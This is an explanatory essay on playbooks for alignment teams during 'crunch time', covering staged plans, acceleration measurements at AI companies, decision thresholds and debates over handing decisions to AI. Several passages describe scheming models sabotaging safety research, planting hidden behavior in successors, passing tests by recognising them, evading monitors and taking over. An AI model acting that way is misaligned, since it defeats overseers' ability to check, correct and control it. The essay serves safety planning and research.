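# Crunch-time playbooks for alignment teams that work with AI agents

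## What crunch time is and what a playbook has to settle

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Until recently, people did almost all of it. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems now plan to give much of this research to the systems themselves, so that each generation helps make the next one safe. This plan would matter most during crunch time, the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but people can still control the systems and direct their work. A safety team would then have far more labor than ever before, but possibly less than a year to use it. A playbook is a written plan for who does what during this period once specified conditions are met.

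Crunch time may be close or may already have begun, depending on how much of a speed-up counts as great. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, AI systems in the company's research organization did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of labor for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that by early 2027 its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in AI and other sensitive fields. OpenAI says people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether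 to scale up or pause.

### Agents, automated labor and what they are good at

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and web search. It consists of a model and surrounding software, often called a scaffold, that gives the model its tools and passes the result of each step back to it. If a researcher wants to know whether a change in training makes a model more honest, an agent might write the code, start the run, read the error message if it crashes, fix the bug and write up the result.

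Automated labor is research work that agents do. A team gets more of it mainly by paying for computing power, not by hiring. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses more than $600 of it a day at the prices the company charges outside customers, and the top tenth of users use more than $7,000 each. Supervision is harder to scale. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

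The usual measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task, METR averages the times of the people who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the average human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

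A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is someone with little background on the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. In May 2026, METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

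For an alignment team, the biggest limitation is that METR's tasks are scored automatically. A hard-to-check task is one that no reliable test can score, so assessing the work takes judgment. One example is finding out whether a model has become more honest or only better at hiding its lies. An easy-to-check task would be improving a monitor so that it catches more of the sabotage the team planted, without more false alarms. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

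There are reasons to expect this gap to last. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) points out that when a task is easy to check, developers can train models directly on it, and an agent working on it can see that it has failed and keep trying. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), observes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. So a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how far to trust an agent with the parts of alignment research that depend on judgment.

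### Where the phrase comes from

The term "crunch time" predates AI agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, used it for the whole present era, which he likened to the last hour of study before an exam. By 2021, people on alignment research forums were using "final crunch time" more narrowly, for the last few months or years before the arrival of AI systems whose mistakes would be dangerous. They reasoned that if most alignment work was going to happen in that period, the main job until then was to prepare the people who would do it. Those people should already know the relevant fields, be quick to learn new AI tools, and have practiced working at full capacity (one suggestion was to test how much rest made them most productive). People tended to drop the word "final" when they used the term. A later post, *Slowing AI*, puts crunch time shortly before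 developers deploy the models that matter most.

These uses define the period by how near it is to danger, which is hard to observe. Ajeya Cotra tied it to something a company could in principle observe, the moment when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at a leading AI company. Cotra led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024 and has since joined METR. In an interview published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Cotra said that after this moment, progress that people had expected to take ten years or more might take one or two, or even six months. Cotra proposes shifting as much of the new AI labor as possible from building stronger AI to protecting against it. Alignment comes first, since everything else depends on it, followed by defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases and by tools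 that help people reason and negotiate.

Cotra concedes that this plan can sound crazy, since it relies on AI to solve a problem that AI creates. In its defense, Cotra points to the history of cars, which gave criminals new ways to operate but were also used by the police. The difference with AI is the deadline. Cotra would much prefer the transition to take ten or twenty years instead of about one, but thinks the plan would still be needed then, because people would have to decide how to use the extra time, and protective work by AI is a large part of the answer.

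### When the idea works and when it fails

The plan needs a window in which AI systems are good enough to transform safety research but are not yet uncontrollable or creating unacceptable risks. People must be able to notice that they are approaching this window. Cotra wants it to last at least six months or a year, even without any drastic slowdown. The systems must be good at safety work as well as at making better AI.

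If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a playbook wouldn't help because there would be almost no time to use it. Probably nobody would notice until too late, and only safety work finished beforehand would count.

A less obvious failure comes from the order in which AI systems gain abilities. They might become brilliant at AI research while remaining useless for anything else, perhaps able only to make future models learn from less data. A company could then know for six months that crunch time had come without having any AI that could help its safety team. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that such a narrow system isn't very threatening in itself. Cotra replied that it might still happen to find a training method that quickly produces a general and very powerful system, so the company would still face a sudden jump, after a long warning it couldn't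 use.

That probably isn't very likely for technical alignment work, because much of it looks like ordinary machine-learning research. Cotra reports that the friends who were getting big speed-ups from AI were safety researchers. The danger is greater for work such as moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. Cotra suggests using systems that are good at AI research to train other systems in the missing skills. Companies do choose which skills to prioritize, though a safety team may have little say in the choice. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this a lower priority because self-improving AI and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

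AI could also develop dangerous abilities before protective ones. Wiblin's example was a model that is very good at designing viruses and arrives before any system that understands medicine and society well enough to devise countermeasures. Cotra sees this as a reason for people to specialize now in the work AI will be slowest to help with, such as stockpiling protective equipment.

The systems may also be capable of safety work but not motivated to do it. A misaligned system might help willingly with AI research while quietly doing a bad job on alignment. If people check everything, checking becomes the bottleneck and much of the speed is lost, but if they stop checking, they may give untrustworthy systems the means to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic about control techniques, which get useful work out of a model without having to trust it, at least for early systems that are not yet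 vastly smarter than people. More recent evidence somewhat weakens the case for that optimism. One of the main ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI is progressively less able to rely on this.

Cotra's own guess about the likeliest failure is more mundane than any of these: the companies never move enough labor to safety.

Crunch time may not be a single period with a recognizable beginning, as the term suggests. The most important decisions could come in several bursts, be spread over years, or fall at different times for a research team and for a government. A team might also stay unsure whether crunch time has begun. If its members put the chance at about 50% for a whole year, a plan that requires certainty will not start that year.

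### What a playbook is, and whether anyone has one

AI companies already publish a good deal about safety, but little of it is in the form of a playbook. The best-known documents are safety frameworks, which are public commitments about risk. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* compares the three main ones, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under each, the company watches for specified dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, for example, commits to certain protections once its models pass a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons. A framework lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments, but it doesn't set out what researchers should do day to day.

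A research agenda describes what to study. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the field's agendas and the papers under each. A team could agree with every item on the list and still not know how to divide the work among, say, twelve people and several hundred agents.

The closest thing to a published playbook may be *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for an imaginary developer named Magma. It describes itself as "a rough-and-ready playbook" and distinguishes itself from safety frameworks because it isn't meant to be enforced. It also argues for preparing. If AI assistance made research ten times faster for eight months, those months would hold more than six years of progress at the old rate. But the plan warns that if developers got such help today, much of it would be wasted, because very few people have thought hard about how to evaluate whether an AI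 system is safe. The plan mostly covers the priorities of a whole company and has much less on how to run a team day to day. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, another plan from outside the labs, has four phases and is frank about its odds, calling a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome.

As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a complete playbook of this kind, though companies have published the goal of using human-level AI to do alignment work. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* finds this goal at the center of the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and of independent plans by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Pachocki wants OpenAI to focus its increasingly automated research on alignment, but describes only aims and no procedure.

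Anthropic comes closest to linking a condition to a response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap once its models cross a threshold for automated research. Those goals have dates. By January 2027, for example, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive records of critical AI development and to use AI to search them for problems. But the public roadmap has no procedure for assigning research to agents, checking that research or moving agents between projects. In October 2026, Anthropic also retired the roadmap's alignment goal in its existing form while it considers which goals would work best. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap, and any company may have fuller unpublished plans.

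### The five decisions

A hypothetical team of twelve alignment researchers at an AI company runs four projects, with three people on each. The projects are a monitor that flags sabotage by agents, a set of tests for deception, a method for reading a model's internal computations, and a study of why good behavior in training sometimes fails to carry over to new situations. One Monday, the company gives the team enough computing power to run 300 agents throughout every working day.

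That is 25 agents per person, about eight times the ratio at OpenAI in August 2026. If each agent turns in one piece of work a day, and the twelve people spend their whole workday reading, they can give each piece about 19 minutes. If all 300 are four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeed, and the agents need help as often as OpenAI's did, each person will also have to step in at least a dozen times a day. A playbook for this team has to settle five things.

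1. When does it start? The team needs an agreed sign and someone with the authority to act on it. Candidates include the share of AI research that AI itself performs, one of three things tracked in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Perhaps the right moment was months before that Monday, when there was still time to prepare. Without an agreement, the twelve could use up a good part of a short window arguing about whether it has opened.

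2. Who does what? All twelve have been running experiments, and agents can now run far more of them. Somebody has to choose the questions, somebody has to judge the answers, and somebody has to be able to shut the agents down.

3. How do people assign work? "Find out why good behavior fails to carry over" is a fair request to make of a colleague of five years. An agent with no memory of the project may need a narrower question, a budget and a description of what would count as an answer.

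4. How do people check it? For the sabotage monitor a test can do much of the checking. For the study of training, 19 minutes may not be enough to find the flaw in a plausible report, so the team has to decide which work gets a careful reading and what happens to the rest.

5. How does effort move? Suppose that after two weeks the agents have made the monitor much better and have produced nothing but confident nonsense about the model's internal computations. The team could put more agents on the monitor, where they are useful, or more people on the other project, where they are needed. It has to know who makes that choice, on what evidence, and how soon.

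## Stages of the plan and the signals that start each one

The most detailed public plan with stages is the AI 2040 alignment roadmap, by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. It supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they wrote with four other named authors. *AI 2040* recommends what governments should do, through a scenario in which the US and China act to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The roadmap covers Plan C, Greenblatt and Larsen's name for a less favorable case in which a single company has to manage mostly on its own.

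Plan C assumes that a responsible company is in the lead, with competitors 1 to 12 months behind. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, though they still lean toward going ahead. In effect, the lead limits how long the company can pause building stronger systems and work on safety instead. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which covers an earlier set of five plans, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% with the most institutional support and 75% with the least. Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as a very rough draft and expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice.

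An earlier staged plan, Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024), divides what a developer like Anthropic would have to do into three chapters: preparation, a period in which AI systems do much of the safety work, and the period after that. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that Bowman gave no clear exit plan, so readers couldn't judge whether the earlier steps led anywhere acceptable. Greenblatt and Larsen's exit is to hand the work over to AI systems that deserve to be trusted with it.

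### The four stages

The preparation stage has already begun. In this stage, AI systems are too weak to pose major existential risks directly and not yet good enough to transform safety research. It ends when AI speeds up AI research labor more than threefold, or when AI can do virtually everything a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. A threefold speed-up of labor means that researchers do about three days' work in a day. AI itself doesn't necessarily improve three times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power.

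The next stage is mitigation and elicitation. Mitigation means limiting the harm that untrustworthy systems could do. By this point, a system might plausibly be scheming (pretending to be aligned while pursuing its own goals) and be capable enough for that to matter. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that such a system would plant hidden behavior in later models. They worry next about sabotage of safety research, then about AI gaining political influence inside the company. They rank escape over the internet lower because most of the computing power an AI would want is already inside the company.

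Elicitation means getting the best work out of systems that could do it but don't by default. The roadmap roughly estimates how much could be gained. During the stage when AI speeds up AI research labor by 3 to 15 times, Greenblatt expects it to speed up safety research by only about 3 times on average. One version of the estimate raises the first speed-up to the power of 0.6, which gives a safety speed-up that rises from about 1.9 times to 5.1 times over the stage. Safety research lags because it is less well understood and harder to check. If this is right, the safety team falls further behind the people building the next model as the stage goes on, even though its work gets faster.

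The pause starts when systems reach the minimum capability for handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen define this as enough general ability that people could let the systems run AI research and safety work, provided the systems were also aligned and some narrow gaps in their skills had been fixed. Because the threshold covers only ability, a system could pass it and still be thoroughly untrustworthy. The company uses the pause to find out whether its systems are untrustworthy and, if so, to fix them. It stops increasing their general capability and spends most of its lead on this work, but saves some because the AI systems will also need time after the handoff.

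The reason to wait until the handoff threshold before pausing is that the later a company pauses, the more its systems can help with safety work. Beyond the threshold, the extra help is probably not worth the extra risk. Greenblatt and Larsen expect progress to be limited by how fast people can understand and check the research, so smarter systems would mostly add to the work waiting to be checked. But the argument holds only if people can control the systems all the way up to the threshold. If control is likely to fail sooner, pausing sooner looks better, and a company with a large lead has time to do so. Slowing down early may not even reduce that lead if rivals progress mainly by stealing the leader's models.

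This threshold is a much vaguer trigger than the previous one. Larsen's 80% range for how much such systems would speed up AI research is 5 to 100 times. To decide when to pause, a company would have to test the systems on the tasks that matter after handoff, many of which are hard to check, rather than watch a single number.

After handoff, people no longer need an overall strategy, because the AI systems have taken over that job. The systems may still be in a difficult position, since they have to keep each new generation of AI aligned while either staying ahead of less careful competitors or stopping them. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch several ways this could end, including an alignment method with low enough overhead that everyone adopts it, regulation, winning the race outright, and sabotage.

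One signal can come at any stage of the plan. Under the roadmap, a company that catches one of its working models scheming should reconsider where it uses that model, inform the public, and keep records good enough to convince outsiders who suspect the incident was staged. Ideally, the company would also keep its AI systems from learning that it had caught one. Simply training the bad behavior away is risky because this may teach the model to avoid detection.

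### What the late-2026 numbers measure

The first threshold may already have passed. No company directly publishes how much its research labor has accelerated, so a team has to infer it from other measures.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task is done, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the degree of automation. The scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Near the top, an AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.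 Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work but reached full autonomy on none of it.

The index measures who does the work and gives little information about speed. If the 26% took no time and the other 74% went no faster than before, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The real effect is probably larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, but the index doesn't show by how much. As OpenAI points out, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort as automation proceeds, and they increasingly determine the overall speed.

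The share of code written by AI is a still weaker guide. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* was followed by Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A share above 90% has hardly any room left to rise, so it can't signal anything that happens next. The amount of code can still rise. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the effect on research from this increase. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025, allowed for coding being only part of a researcher's job, and applied several standard economic models. Under all of them, Kwa estimated that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and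 the estimate is too high if agents write wordier code than people.

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with far more access than outsiders usually get. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't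 retrace the whole argument.

A doubling of overall progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because it takes much more than a doubling of labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. Suppose, to take simple numbers, that each used to supply half. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

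0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the starting figures, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's guess for the present is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

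The same arithmetic, run backward, shows that the roadmap's first threshold is rather low. Three times the labor gives about 1.7 times the improvement in methods, and so about 1.4 times the overall progress. METR's central estimate is well above that, and even the lower figure that includes other companies' models is about equal to it. The stage of mitigation and elicitation has therefore probably begun at Anthropic, unless the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range. Greenblatt doesn't seem to have expected this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which would have been below the roadmap's threshold.

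In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

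Some of the disagreement comes from what each company counted. Code that AI writes while a person steers counts toward both the AI share in Google's figures and the 88%. Similarly, Claude writes nearly all the code at Anthropic but leads only about a quarter of the research. A steady capability index also doesn't rule out faster work inside the company. If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, researchers may just reach it sooner. And a model released today reflects research from months ago, so a capability index will tend to lag behind a survey of how people are working this week.

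When a model beats the trend, someone still has to judge how much of the gain came from AI assistance and how much from computing power. METR and Google DeepMind reached different answers, but about different companies, so both could be right. Google DeepMind's own account also changed within weeks. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

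None of these measures is specific to alignment research. METR's finding concerns tasks with clear answers, and results may be quite different for messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the horizons companies observed in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A company could therefore pass the threshold for AI research as a whole while its alignment team was getting little help. The team of twelve may be better able to judge when to reorganize by how much faster its own four projects are going.

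### Acting on a signal that may be false

A team can have a precise threshold and still be unsure whether it has been met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets one for "dramatically accelerated progress." As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it called a speed-up of more than a factor of 2 plausible. METR calculated from the document's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

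In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had. So even the people with the best data could disagree for months about whether a numerical trigger had been met.

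A team in that position can at least decide beforehand how sure it needs to be. Let p be the probability that the signal is real. If the team changes its plan and the signal turns out to be false, it pays F, the cost of a false alarm. If it carries on and the signal turns out to be real, it pays M, the cost of missing it. On average, then, changing the plan costs (1 − p) × F and carrying on costs p × M. The team should switch when the first is smaller than the second:

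(1 − p) × F < p × M, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless switch would waste one month of the team's work and a missed signal would waste nine. Then F = 1 and M = 9, and the team should switch at any probability above 10%. At exactly 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 months either way (0.9 × 1 for switching and 0.1 × 9 for carrying on). At 50%, carrying on loses 4.5 months on average and switching loses half a month, so if these estimates are even roughly right, the team shouldn't wait for certainty.

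The threshold depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50%, and if a miss is 99 times as harmful, it falls to 1%. This rule is easy to use but also easy to abuse, because M, the harm from a miss, largely determines the answer and is a guess about something that has never happened. The probability estimate can be skewed too, since it usually comes from the company that would have to slow down. It helps to write down both harms before the signal arrives.

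The rule also leaves out the option of finding out more. Suppose the team of twelve puts the chance at 30%. Switching immediately loses 0.7 months on average. If a one-week test could settle the question, and a week's delay loses half a month when the signal is real, then testing first loses only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 months on average, plus the resources the test uses. But a good test can take much longer than a week. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic, which would be a large part of a six-month window.

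A team can also switch in stages. It might reassign two people when a signal has a 10% chance of being real, and everyone at 50%. It should also expect false alarms. Nine in ten of the signals it acts on at 10% will be false, and after the fourth or fifth futile reorganization people may stop taking them seriously. Each false alarm therefore does more harm than the last, which the formula doesn't reflect unless somebody updates F.

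The stages need different thresholds because mistakes do more harm at some stages than at others. Starting mitigation too early wastes some effort on monitors that nobody needs yet. Pausing too early uses up part of the company's lead, which it can't get back. A false alarm at handoff gives control to systems that aren't ready for it, which may be impossible to undo. With F = 99 and M = 1, the rule would require 99% confidence before handoff.

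In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay wouldn't depend on measuring a speed-up. The proposal also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

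A company can hardly miss a new model as a trigger, though somebody would still have to define "much stronger". The wait would give an alignment team a predictable period to test the model, and perhaps to use it for safety research if the rules allowed that. A company with a one-month lead would fall behind if it waited 60 days on its own, which is a good reason to bind every company at once. But the wait would end regardless of the test results, unless the government used its power to block the next training run. The roadmap's pause, by contrast, is supposed to last until the systems are fit to take over or the company can't wait any longer.

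### Handing over the decisions

The last stage, handing decisions over to AI systems, is the most contested. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues for deliberately choosing when to hand off instead of sliding into it. As AI systems improve, a company that insists on human decisions becomes slower than its rivals, and past some level of capability people can't control the systems anyway. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies both to build stronger systems too quickly and to keep up the appearance of human control for too long. The handoff then happens without anyone deciding on it, because people become too slow to follow what is going on.

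Redwood Research proposes handing off to AI systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research, its implementation and strategy. Weaker systems are less likely to be scheming, and if they are, people have a better chance of catching them and the systems have a harder time taking over. A company wouldn't lose much speed by stopping at that level, since systems no smarter than the best human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. The systems could then work out whether to build anything smarter.

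The systems must not be scheming, and they must stay corrigible, meaning they accept correction from the people or institution in charge of them. They must also be good at work that gets little feedback, such as foreseeing new safety problems, judging how to align the next generation of systems, and deciding when to slow down. A system that is excellent at machine-learning experiments but poor at this kind of judgment would not qualify.

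The initial systems don't have to be perfect. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation of systems makes the next one more aligned, wiser and more competent, so that small flaws shrink over time. If the initial systems are good in most respects but weak at strategy, for example, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems are ready. Given a good start, Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%, even with a lead of only about a month.

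That figure offers limited reassurance because it depends on a good start, and getting one is most of the problem. Redwood Research mostly sets scheming aside as something to solve separately, though it agrees that scheming accounts for much of the difficulty. It also acknowledges that the basin may not exist or may be very hard to reach. Even a company inside the basin would have to keep doing extra safety work to stay there. That work might be negligible, or it might take ten times the effort that goes into making the systems more capable, in which case a month's lead wouldn't last long.

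A more basic difficulty with evidence is that people can't reliably check the work that makes handoff valuable, so they can't directly observe whether the systems do it well (the same limit affects review during every earlier stage). They have to infer it from tests on other tasks, and a system that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could pass all of them.

The strongest argument for a quick handoff is therefore that the alternatives may be worse. Redwood Research thinks it is probably the best option for a company that is in a rush and can't get more time, but says that rushing poses huge risks and that more time would be far better. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are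 in much better shape. The disagreement is mainly about what is politically possible. If all the leading companies can stop together, there is little reason to accept the risks of a hurried handoff. Plan C assumes they can't, which makes both M and F large in the formula. A threshold of 99% would then be too strict, though nobody knows by how much.

The question became a public argument the same month. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited Amodei's past remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains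 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favors surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. A few days later, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

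Amodei's distinction is sensible, but the handoff Redwood Research describes falls somewhere in the middle. People would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how Earth should be governed. AI systems would decide how to align their successors, when to make them more capable and how to deal with rival projects, which is a good deal more than driving a car. A company that promises to keep humans in charge still has to tell its alignment team whether a person must approve the training of the next model, and what happens if that person can no longer understand the reasons for it.

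## Which jobs stay with people

Until handoff, people keep part of the alignment work. In choosing which part, it helps more to know what makes a task easy or hard to automate than to list what agents currently do well, because that list goes out of date within months. Two writers have sorted the work with this in mind.

### How soon agents can do each kind of work

David Demitri Africa wrote *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* in March 2026 for a team that both does and funds alignment research. Africa lists five properties of a task that matter for automation: whether people can check the result easily, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields the task draws on. These properties tend to go together, so Africa sorts the work into four categories.

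Specified execution, where someone has already decided what to do, is the easiest work to automate. Examples include running a standard set of tests on a new model or building a monitoring scheme from a written description. Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this work within 6 to 12 months, or by sometime between September 2026 and March 2027.

In open-ended technical work, researchers know the field and its methods but still have to work out an approach. Examples are designing a new test for sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear) and identifying what part of a model's internal circuitry represents. Africa forecast that by the middle of 2027 researchers could delegate open-ended experiments, but not a full cycle of research. The forecast was based on time horizons, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. If these started at 14.5 hours and doubled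 every 129 days, they would reach four to five days by April 2027, and tasks of about a week would be feasible by the middle of the year. If they doubled every 90 days instead, researchers would by then be managing mostly or entirely AIs.

There seems to be a slip in the units. After a year, the 129-day trend gives

14.5 × 2^(365/129) ≈ 103 hours

which is four to five days only if a day has 24 hours. Time horizons count human working time, so 103 hours is about 13 eight-hour days. On the same trend, horizons would have passed a 40-hour working week in September 2026. Africa does mention that 14.5 hours may be an overestimate, which pulls the other way, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons this long. Still, anyone planning from this forecast should probably move it earlier.

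Africa thinks the main bottleneck is making vague concerns precise. Researchers who worry about deceptive models, for example, have to define deception exactly enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test detects the right thing. In three of the five research agendas Africa looked at, the researchers said explicitly that they hadn't found the right questions. An AI can suggest 20 definitions, but a person has to recognize the one that captures the original worry. Africa expected this help to make people perhaps twice as productive, and didn't expect a larger change within 18 months, or before about September 2027. Africa admits that the evidence is thin, because there was no obvious benchmark for the skill.

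Strategic judgment will probably be the last job to be automated. It includes deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing, revising the team's view of the main dangers, and judging how far to trust a model when the evidence is mixed. Africa's evidence for this is mostly that nobody had claimed to automate strategic judgment. It might also become unnecessary. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, thinks people may be able to verify a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) through several independent lines of evidence. If that works, a team mainly has to gather enough evidence and weigh it. But if aligning a very capable system takes an argument that people can't follow, strategic judgment matters a great deal.

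Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (November 2026) divides alignment work by purpose. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has settled the team's aim. Conceptual research means working out what the aim should be, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt likens empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

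Both writers expect agents to take over experiments well before they can choose what to measure. Cotton-Barratt concedes that researchers currently do both tasks together and that designing the measure is often the hardest part. But Cotton-Barratt treats the tasks separately because AI could easily automate one without the other.

Africa and Cotton-Barratt divide the work slightly differently. Africa classes a new test for sycophancy as open-ended technical work, while Cotton-Barratt classes all test design as conceptual research. Africa's division seems more useful for the team of twelve, which has a project on tests for deception. Agents can write test scenarios in bulk, but a person should decide what counts as deception.

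*Africa* has no separate category for direct alignment work, and it should have one. Auditing training data might count as specified execution because someone can write down what to look for, but an error in the audit can go straight into the next model, whereas a bad experiment does harm only if people believe it. A team therefore has to consider how much harm a mistake could do as well as how easily an agent can do the task.

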